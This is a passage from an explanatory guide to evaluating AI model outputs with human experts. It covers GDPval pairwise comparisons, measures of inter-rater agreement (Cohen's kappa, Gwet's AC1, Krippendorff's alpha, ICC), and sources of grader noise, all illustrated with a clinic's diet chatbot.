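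### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) applies pairwise comparison to professional work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product that the professional made in response. Completing a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. At least three other people reviewed each task.

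For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, for example, and Grok's work occasionally included its own name. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert work.

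Two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If one grader called a tie and the other chose a winner, this counted as half an agreement. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Agreement also depends on how similar the two items are, so the 71% does not mean these experts were worse judges than No More Marking's teachers. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and OpenAI still recommends using experts.

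In the original GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, a figure Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI did not include GDPval in the results it published with *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, and the current scores come from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scale. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so there is no clear leader.

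These are Elo ratings, as used in chess. They follow the same formula as Bradley and Terry's model, usually scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual scale, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat that model 82% of the time. The ratings don't show how often either model would beat a professional, and Artificial Analysis does not name the judge that makes the comparisons.

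GDPval leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, conversation with other people or specialised commercial software. The experts can use all their tacit knowledge when they compare two pieces of work, but only on tasks that someone could specify fully in writing. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, and the clinic's patients regularly leave out context too.

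### What a preference leaves out

A comparison can produce a winner even when both answers are dangerous. If one version of the chatbot recommends toast for a low blood sugar reading and the other recommends chocolate, the dietitian has to pick one or call a tie. The scale built from these comparisons has no fixed zero, since adding 5 points to every item's score would leave all the predictions about which item wins unchanged.

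A win rate counts all losses equally, which can hide large differences between them. For GDPval, researchers asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better.

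One remedy is to compare each output with fixed examples of known quality, which *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues) calls benchmark rating. If the dietitians picked out borderline answers to set a pass mark, the clinic can reuse those answers as the examples. A new answer that the dietitians regularly prefer to these examples is probably good enough.

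An expert's choice between two outputs doesn't show why they preferred one. GDPval's experts therefore wrote detailed justifications, which the researchers grouped by theme. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Engineers can act on these reasons, but writing them down takes up some of the time that comparing is supposed to save.

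People may also prefer an answer because it looks good. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in GDPval partly because of its layout and slide design, although GPT-5 was more accurate. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a prompt that consisted mostly of formatting checks, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Formatting is part of a professional's job, so the experts weren't necessarily wrong to reward it. Benton and Gallacher found that experienced examiners didn't favour long essays any more when comparing than when marking. But they quote a study of filmed speaking tests in which the candidates' personality and looks influenced the judges. In the clinic, experts could prefer a warm, well-organised answer to a blunt one that gives safer advice.

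### Comparison or rubric for the diet chatbot

Comparison is useful for deciding which of several outputs is better, particularly when the difference is hard to put into words. The clinic needs a rubric when it has to check whether an answer meets a requirement.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which of two safe versions should the clinic use? | Comparison |
| Which wording would least alarm a newly diagnosed patient? | Comparison |
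| Does the chatbot tell users with a low reading to take sugar first? | Rubric |
| Is the chatbot good enough to stay in use? | Rubric with a pass mark |
| What should the engineers fix next? | Rubric, plus the dietitians' comments |
| Has the chatbot improved since March? | Either, if the questions are comparable and the rubric is the same for both months |

To choose between the two versions, the dietitians should first check all 160 answers against the mandatory criteria. If the new version advises extra insulin for a low reading even once, the engineer has to fix that before anyone's preference matters. The dietitians can then compare the answers, allowing ties and giving a one-sentence reason for each choice.

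They should also break the result down by type of question. The new version's 60 wins out of 80 could consist of 55 wins in 60 questions about recipes and only 5 in 20 about medicines and meals. The difference on the scale would still be 1.10, but the clinic would be wrong to switch before finding out why the new version loses so often on medicines.

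## How is agreement between experts measured, and how much is there?

One dietitian made all 80 choices between the old and new versions of the chatbot. If her colleague would have preferred the old one, the clinic's decision depends on who made the choices. The 92% pass rate may also depend on who did the grading. The clinic can check by having two dietitians grade the same answers without seeing each other's grades. Counting the matches is easy, but the count can be misleading, and statisticians still disagree about how to correct it.

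### Agreement and luck

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers that two people grade the same way, and some of it happens by chance. Suppose two dietitians each pass 92% of answers, chosen at random. Both would pass about 84.6% of the answers (0.92 × 0.92) and both would fail about 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08), so they would agree on about 85%.

In 1960 the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that takes this into account, now called *Cohen's kappa*:

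κ = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement to expect if the two people's decisions were unrelated but each kept their own pass rate. If the pass rates are p and q, then

e = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Kappa is 1 if two graders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative in 2001. *Gwet's AC1* has the same form but a different figure for expected agreement, where m is the average of the two pass rates:

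AC1 = (a − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), with γ = 2 × m × (1 − m)

### The same agreement, two different results

Suppose two dietitians grade two batches of 100 answers and agree on 80 in each.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 78 |
| Both fail | 35 | 2 |
| Only dietitian A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only dietitian B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Pass rate of each dietitian | 55% | 88% |
| Expected agreement for kappa (e) | 0.505 | 0.789 |
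| **Kappa** | **0.60** | **0.05** |
| Expected agreement for AC1 (γ) | 0.495 | 0.211 |
| **AC1** | **0.60** | **0.75** |

For the first batch, e is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ 0.495 = 0.60. For the second, e is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.789) ÷ 0.211 = 0.05. Two people who each passed 88% of the answers at random would agree on about 79% of them, barely less than the dietitians' 80%.

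Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *prevalence paradox*, because it appears when one grade is much more common than the other. The low kappa is less surprising if one counts only the failures. In the first batch, at least one dietitian failed 55 answers, and both failed 35 of them. In the second, at least one failed 22 answers, and both failed only 2. If the clinic sent the failed answers from the second batch to its engineers, the answers they received would depend almost entirely on which dietitian graded them. Both dietitians would still report a pass rate of 88%, so the monthly figure would look dependable.

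If one dietitian passes every answer and her colleague fails at least one, kappa is 0. This happened in some tasks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI. Two raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. When two raters give every item the same score, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Reporting it as 0.00 makes perfect agreement look like no agreement.

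### Which figure to trust

*Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a handbook chapter by Gwet, presents AC1 as "paradox-resistant". AC1 is based on a different idea of lucky agreement. Gwet assumes that graders are certain about some items and guess on the others by tossing a fair coin. Only the guesses produce lucky agreement, and they do so half the time. Nobody can observe how often graders guess, so Gwet estimates it from the mix of grades, reasoning that an even mix may be a sign of guessing. The estimate is 4 × m × (1 − m), and γ is half of that.

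As a result, when both people have the same pass rate, the expected agreement for kappa is at least 0.5 and rises as the grades become more lopsided, while for AC1 it is at most 0.5 and falls. AC1 is then at least as high as kappa, and often much higher.

Some evidence favours AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) compared the measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and preferred AC1, though Gwet was a co-author. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a simulation in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. Its researchers recommend AC1 for small samples with lopsided grades.

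Vach and Gerke (2023) make the main case against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that 2 × m × (1 − m) is the rate at which two unrelated graders, each with pass rate m, would *disagree*, which is an odd thing to subtract from observed agreement. They also show that AC1 can be high when graders agree as little as their pass rates allow. If two graders each pass 90% of items, they can disagree on at most 20%. At that minimum of 80% agreement, they never fail the same item, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

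The two batches support this criticism. Gwet's estimate implies that at least one dietitian was guessing on 99% of the first batch and 42% of the second. These figures differ only because the first batch had a more even mix of good and bad answers. If the dietitians had graded the second batch without reading it, AC1 would still have been 0.73, compared with the 0.75 they achieved.

Kappa also has a weakness when failures are rare, because it then relies on very few answers. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.17 to 0.27 for the second batch, compared with 0.44 to 0.75 for the first. The second batch therefore provides almost no evidence that the dietitians can recognise a bad answer, but its kappa of 0.05 doesn't prove that they can't.

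The clinic should put more weight on kappa, because it needs to know whether its dietitians identify the same failures. It could also have them grade a batch in which about half the answers look suspicious, for example because the patient complained. This would give a more precise kappa, but only for that batch. The clinic should still use the random monthly sample for the pass rate.

### More graders and finer grades

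Cohen's kappa works for two graders, while *Fleiss's kappa* covers three or more, as long as every answer has the same number of grades. It uses the share of pairs of graders who agree. If all three dietitians pass an answer, all three pairs agree, but if one fails it, only one pair in three does. Suppose all three pass 70 of 100 answers and all three fail 10. Of the other 20, half get two passes and one fail, and half get one pass and two fails. The average agreement is 0.80 + 0.20 × ⅓ = 0.867. The overall pass rate is 80%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and Fleiss's kappa is (0.867 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.58.

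On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are nearly the same judgement, but ordinary kappa treats them as a complete disagreement. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when two grades are close. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the grades. *AC2* is the weighted version of AC1.

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement:

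α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

It works for categories, ordered grades and numerical scores, with any number of graders. It also allows for missing grades, which would suit a clinic where each dietitian grades whatever she has time for.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is used for numerical scores, such as a rubric total. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders and random error. It has several versions, and only some count a constant difference between graders as error. If one dietitian always gives ten points less than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but don't agree. A clinic that applies a pass mark needs a version that counts this difference.

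Another choice is between the reliability of one person's score and that of an average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI grading, alpha was 0.57 for a single annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, while the ICC for the average of a panel was 0.80. A standard formula links the two kinds of figure. If one grade has reliability r, the average of k grades has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

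With r at 0.57, the average of three grades has a reliability of 0.80. The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent.

The table is partly based on a comparison by James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data.

| Measure | Type of grade | Number of graders | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories, such as pass/fail | Two, or an average over pairs | Includes agreement by luck |
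| Cohen's kappa | Categories; ordered grades if weighted | Two | Unstable when one grade is rare |
| Fleiss's kappa | Categories | Three or more, the same number for each answer | Unstable when one grade is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more, gaps allowed | Low when most scores are similar |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | Several versions with different meanings |
| AC1 | Categories | Two or more | Can be high when people disagree about the rare grade |
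| AC2 | Ordered grades or numerical scores | Two or more | Can be high when scores cover a narrow range |

The prevalence paradox has a counterpart on rating scales. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated AI-written fact-checks. For the coherence of the justifications, 92% of their scores were within one point of each other, but alpha was −0.04. Across all six qualities, alpha averaged 0.16 and AC2 averaged 0.76. If nearly every text gets a similar score, small differences of opinion are as large as the differences between texts, so alpha is low. The annotators may well share a standard, but we can't tell from these scores whether they would recognise a bad text.

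### Physicians reviewing criteria and applying them

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark from Japan, contains both situations, with largely the same physicians. It adapts 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese health care. An American phone number or drug name in a criterion can make good advice look wrong in Japan. A language model drafted the changes and a specialist corrected them. Two other physicians then independently reviewed each criterion and marked it as having no issue or as needing a minor fix, a major fix or deletion.

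The two reviewers gave the same label 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero. About 97% of the labels (1,978 of 2,046) were "no issue", and two reviewers who independently chose that label at that rate would agree about 94% of the time by chance. AC1, calculated from the same totals, would be about 0.93.

Hisada and colleagues interpret the high agreement as confirmation that the earlier steps produced good criteria, not as a measure of reliability. This is sensible, but the low kappa is also informative. The two physicians raised 68 objections on at least 65 different criteria, so they both objected to three criteria at most. Each accepted nearly everything the other wanted to change. Unless most of the objections were matters of taste, a third reviewer would probably have found more problems.

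The physicians also judged whether a chatbot's answer to each conversation met each criterion. On 911 criteria worded identically for both, they agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement was 18 percentage points lower than in the review, but kappa was much higher because answers met about half of the criteria, which made agreement by chance much less likely.

A kappa of 0.51 still leaves a lot of disagreement, some of which may come from flaws in the criteria. The two physicians' total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. For example, one physician might give an answer 0.60 and the other 0.84. The diet chatbot's pass mark is 0.72, so that answer would pass with one grader and fail with the other.

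### Fifteen clinicians and one general rubric

*OMNI* is a rubric for health professionals to use on almost any AI output in health care. It contains no criteria for particular cases, so it relies more on the clinician's own judgement. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, describe how they developed it in four stages:

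1. They drew on 69 publications to draft a rubric with six broad qualities, each scored from −10 to +10.
2. A panel of 23 experts revised it over three rounds. They split the broad qualities into ten narrower ones and replaced the long scale with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They left out a neutral option so that graders would have to commit themselves, but added "not applicable".
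3. Fifteen clinicians used the rubric on 250 items, producing 9,600 ratings and 4,010 comments.
4. The clinicians answered a questionnaire about the rubric, and the team made minor changes.

The ten qualities are accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coercion. For each one, the clinician first imagines what an expert would have produced. The clinician then starts at "strongly disagree" and moves up only if the output avoids the faults listed for the lower levels, so the most serious fault determines the rating.

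The pilot covered four tasks:

| Task | Items | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Answering health questions from Reddit | 150, including 50 replies by users tagged as physicians | 4 doctors |
| Making health-related images and videos | 40 | 4 pharmacists |
| Answering training questions for pharmacists | 40 | 3 pharmacists |
| Writing letters from a cancer specialist to a family doctor | 20 | 4 cancer specialists |

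Pairs of clinicians chose exactly the same option 30.8–53.4% of the time, depending on the task. When the team merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, agreement rose to 59.3–79.6%. AC2 with quadratic weights ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

Cornelisse and colleagues conclude from the rise in agreement that clinicians often differed in how strongly they felt rather than in whether they approved. This must be partly true, but merging options also makes agreement by chance more likely. People choosing at random would agree 20% of the time with five options and 33% with three. Even after merging, pairs of clinicians gave different verdicts in at least a fifth of cases, and in about two-fifths on the task with the least agreement.

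The team chose AC2 because lopsided ratings affect it less, but the percentages are more informative here. With quadratic weights, any two neighbouring options get 89% of full credit, even "disagree" and "agree", where one clinician approves of the output and the other doesn't. AC2 can also be high when clinicians share no judgement about which outputs are better. If two clinicians tossed a coin to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree" for every rating, they would get an AC2 of 0.89, higher than any of the pilot's results.

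The rubric can still be useful when agreement on single ratings is low, because large differences between systems can show up across many ratings. On the Reddit questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% favourable ratings on nine of the ten qualities. Replies by users tagged as physicians got at least 45% unfavourable ratings on nine, although the team had not checked who those users were, and a quick forum reply is not formal medical care. Both companies' images and videos got more than 30% unfavourable ratings on nine qualities. Every AI system tested was weak on referencing. For a clinic, OMNI seems better suited to finding weaknesses like these than to deciding whether a particular answer is acceptable.

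The pilot probably measured agreement under favourable conditions, because all the graders were investigators in the study who had trained in Australia, and two had helped design the rubric. Even so, only three of the 15 felt very confident about imagining the expert's version, and eight felt "somewhat confident". Thirteen found the introductory meeting with worked examples helpful. The team did not measure how long the grading took.

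### Near-perfect agreement on facts

Experts agree most when the criteria leave little to judge. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that require reading drawings, charts, scans or maps. Professionals wrote an average of 71 criteria per task, each stating what the grader should find, such as a calculated value with its permitted error or a required field. For each of 50 tasks, three experts in the relevant field independently graded the same piece of AI-produced work. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of criteria, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.996.

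The prevalence paradox can't explain this figure. The team had removed some of the criteria that good work easily passed, so about 30% of the remaining judgements were fails, and the experts agreed on those too. But the experts graded only the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement on minor formatting points might be lower.

The contrast with OMNI comes more from what the experts were asked to judge than from their quality. Singh and colleagues say that such agreement is to be expected from objective checks. An expert had already worked out the right answer and written it into the criterion, so the graders only had to see whether it was there. Two clinicians deciding whether a letter is empathetic have to make the whole judgement themselves.

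The diet chatbot's rubric contains both kinds of criterion. The dietitians should agree almost every time on whether an answer tells the user to test again after 10 to 15 minutes, but they may agree much less on whether an answer would frighten a new patient. A single agreement figure for the whole rubric would hide this difference. The clinic could raise that figure by adding easy criteria or by deleting every criterion on which the dietitians disagree, but the deletions would remove much of what the rubric needs experts for. As James notes, oversimplified instructions can produce high agreement, and consistent graders may still be measuring the wrong thing.

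### Why "substantial agreement" means little

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, it runs as follows:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
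| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. They also made them for kappa, and both Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* object to using them for AC1, which tends to be higher. For the second batch of diet answers, the same grades would show "slight" agreement between the dietitians according to kappa and "substantial" agreement according to AC1. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a question to which annotators rarely answered yes had a kappa of 0.41, which would be "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.85, which would be "almost perfect".

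*IPF-RAG* (Zheng, Rui and colleagues, 2026) reports "substantial" agreement, with an AC2 of 0.805, between physicians who rated AI-written treatment plans for a lung disease from 1 to 5. But most of the scores were between 3 and 5, and two physicians who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random, with equal probability, would get an AC2 of about 0.78. The reported figure is therefore very weak evidence that the physicians agreed on which plans were better.

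Even with the right coefficient, the level of agreement needed depends on the purpose. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to compare two versions of the chatbot over hundreds of answers, since many disagreements will average out. The same kappa would be worryingly low for judging whether the chatbot broke the rule against extra insulin, because each missed failure could injure someone.

### What to report

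A reader needs enough detail to judge the agreement without relying on a label. The most useful thing a clinic can publish is the full table of grades, like the one for the two batches above, because anyone can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer from it. The report should also explain:

- who the graders were, what training they had for the task, and whether they graded alone;
- how many answers they graded and how the clinic chose them;
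- which coefficient the clinic used, with its exact version and any weights, and whether it describes one person's grades or an average;
- how many grades were missing or "not applicable";
- the agreement on each important criterion, and on failures in particular.

Researchers should calculate agreement from the grades people gave before discussing them, because agreement after a discussion shows little about how closely their independent judgements matched. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports its annotators' agreement before they settled their differences, using percentage agreement, kappa and AC1.

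Every coefficient also needs a confidence interval, and standard software may calculate it incorrectly. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that a widely used formula for the uncertainty of Fleiss's kappa is not valid for confidence intervals. An engineer can avoid the problem by resampling the graded answers with replacement thousands of times and recalculating the coefficient each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

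For the second batch, the clinic might write: "Two dietitians independently graded the same 100 answers, drawn at random from March. Each passed 88. They agreed on 80 answers, passing 78 and failing 2. Kappa was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.27) and AC1 was 0.75. Of the 22 answers that at least one dietitian failed, both failed 2." Readers can understand the last sentence without statistical training, and it should be enough to make the clinic look at the 20 answers that only one dietitian failed.

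## Why do experts disagree, and what should be done about it?

Two dietitians graded the same 100 answers and disagreed on 20. Neither was stricter overall, because each failed ten answers that the other passed. Perhaps they care about different kinds of mistake, knew too little about the patients, or were tired. The clinic needs to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

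### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, and one that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, use this comparison to argue that society worries about bias in people's judgement and overlooks noise. They divide noise into three kinds:

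- *Level noise*: some people are stricter than others on average.
- *Pattern noise*: people differ over particular cases. One dietitian may be strict about medicines and another about portions.
- *Occasion noise*: the same person judges the same case differently on another day.

Suppose three dietitians score three answers out of 10.

| Answer about | Dietitian A | Dietitian B | Dietitian C | Average |
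|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A meal plan | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Skipping a meal | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Average** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

C's scores average one point below the group's, which is level noise. If that were her only difference from the others, she would have given the recipe 6 and the skipped meal 4. She gave them 7 and 3, so she is relatively generous about recipes and hard on advice about skipping meals. The variance of the three scores for each answer averages 1.11. Level noise accounts for 0.67 of this, and the other two kinds together account for 0.44. To separate those two, the dietitians would have to score the same answers again later. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the three authors' book, describes pattern noise as often the largest of the three kinds.

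An organisation can measure noise with a *noise audit*, in which many people judge the same cases independently. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than 3.5 years on average. Kahneman told UBS that sentences for a single case could run from 15 days to 15 years. But the cases were hypothetical, and Uhl, a doctoral student whose research the University of Cambridge describes, doubts that busy judges pay much attention to such cases. Some of the apparent noise may therefore be carelessness. Grading stored chatbot answers carries a similar risk, because the patient has already read the answer and the grade seems to have no consequences.

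### Disagreement among HealthBench's physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is close to a noise audit of OpenAI's medical benchmark. For HealthBench, 186 physicians had judged whether chatbots' answers met particular criteria. They made 60,896 yes/no judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

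Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide up the variance in these judgements.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Individual physicians | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 15.8% |
| Unexplained remainder | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is small and consists of level noise, meaning that some physicians grade more strictly overall than others. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criteria's share mostly reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others. In a separate analysis of disagreement itself, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation.

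Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as pattern and occasion noise, which overstates the noise because their model has no term for the individual case. If both physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference also ends up in the remainder. The overall disagreement rate implies that such differences make up roughly a quarter of the remainder. The rest is still by far the largest source of disagreement, and it was hard to predict. A model that used features such as answer length and criterion wording scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

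The clearest clue came from labels that physicians had separately given to some of the conversations.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians' odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% CI 0.82 to 1.25). Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but may each picture a different patient if the patient leaves out their age.

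These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody tested whether adding the missing facts would help. Disagreement was highest (30%) in conversations about seeking context, so some physicians may have disagreed because they had different views on how many questions a chatbot should ask, not because they lacked facts.

The analysis also can't separate pattern noise (lasting differences between physicians) from occasion noise (such as a slip that a physician would correct the next day), because no physician graded the same case twice. The median case had two graders, too few to show how contested it was. Two physicians chosen at random will split 18% of the time on an answer that 10% of all physicians would fail, and 50% of the time on one that half would fail, so a single split isn't enough to tell these answers apart.

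### Biopsies and psychiatric diagnoses

Experts disagree about patients as well as about chatbots. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings of biopsies with reference diagnoses by three pathologists. Overall, 75.3% of the readings matched the reference. The figure was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a growth of abnormal cells that is not cancer but can raise the risk of it. The researchers deliberately chose difficult slides, so pathologists probably agree more often in everyday work.

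Pathologists also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists read the same biopsies twice, months apart. They gave the same diagnosis both times for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. A good part of the disagreement between pathologists about atypia may therefore be occasion noise.

In psychiatry, the patient can also change between interviews. For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, which tested the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, two clinicians interviewed each patient at different times. Kappa for major depression was 0.28. David Kupfer, who chaired the manual's task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial, points out that each clinician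 had only one interview and little other information. Experts who grade a chatbot's answer often know even less about the patient, although the answer stays the same between gradings.

### Giving graders the missing facts

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed three psychiatrists who had graded chatbot answers about mental health. One said that graders have to imagine who will receive an answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

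The clinic can reduce this guessing by showing its dietitians the whole conversation and any patient records that the chatbot could use, but it should show them nothing else. A dietitian who has read in a patient's file that he takes insulin will fail an answer that ignores it, even if the chatbot had no access to the file. When a fact is missing, the rubric can include an assumption for all the dietitians to use, for example that a patient who plans to skip a meal may take insulin. They can then grade whether the chatbot asked about insulin.

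This seems the best remedy to try first because it takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. But the HealthBench analysis suggests that most disagreement would remain.

### Calibration sessions and adjudication

In a *calibration session*, graders mark the same examples and discuss their differences before they grade alone. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists had a 90-minute session, then each scored 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's score ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for how clearly an answer explained the limits of AI. Nobody measured their agreement before the session, so the session may have helped, but it was clearly not enough.

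Calibrated clinicians agreed much more closely when they used *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety rubric for mental health chatbots, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Its developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. That probably helped more than the calibration, since experts tend to agree more when a criterion leaves them less to judge.

Discussion can bring experts closer to agreement on the cases they discuss. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 expert breast pathologists whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia. After two meetings about the same biopsies, agreement rose from 64.1% to 77.2% and kappa from 0.22 to 0.6. The pathologists who gave a second opinion were unanimous on four biopsies, compared with two before, but they were still divided five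 to four on one. On another, ten of 13 had seen atypia at first, but only three of nine did afterwards.

The meetings increased agreement, but we can't tell from the study whether the majority was right before or after them. The study also didn't test the pathologists on new biopsies, where a calibration session needs to improve agreement. The clinic should discuss one set of answers and measure agreement on another.

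*Adjudication* settles disagreements after grading. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), pairs of Kenyan family physicians scored advice from 1 to 5. If their scores differed by one point, the lower one stood. If they differed by more, the pair met to agree on a score, and a third physician decided if they couldn't.

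The final score this procedure gives each answer can hide a lot of disagreement. Even after an orientation, weighted kappa between the physicians ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, depending on the quality they were judging and who or what had written the advice. Some of the lowest values may reflect the prevalence paradox, since the AI models' advice mostly scored above 4. The rule for one-point gaps also turns random disagreement into a bias toward lower scores. When two physicians waver between 4 and 5, they will often record a 4, so advice that is harder to judge gets lower marks even if it is just as good.

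Adjudication works well when one grader has overlooked something. If a dietitian missed the sentence that told a patient to take extra insulin, her colleague can point to it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle disputes about what good care is, and they warn that longer discussions may produce conformity instead of better judgement.

### Correcting for strict graders

An organisation can also leave the grades as they are and adjust for strictness afterwards. The usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI. In its basic form it gives the odds that a grader chooses score k over the score just below it:

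ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion.
- λ is the severity of the grader.
- τₖ is the threshold for reaching score k.

Suppose that θ − δ − τ is 1.4 for an answer on a pass/fail criterion. The odds that a grader of average severity (λ = 0) passes it are e^1.4, or about 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. A stricter grader with λ = 1 passes it 60% of the time. Software estimates all these values together from the grades, so the estimate of θ accounts for how strict the graders were.

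The estimates require different graders to score some of the same outputs. If one dietitian grades only Monday's answers and another grades only Tuesday's, lower scores on Tuesday could mean either a stricter grader or worse answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five graders per output, with some overlap between the sets of outputs that different graders score.

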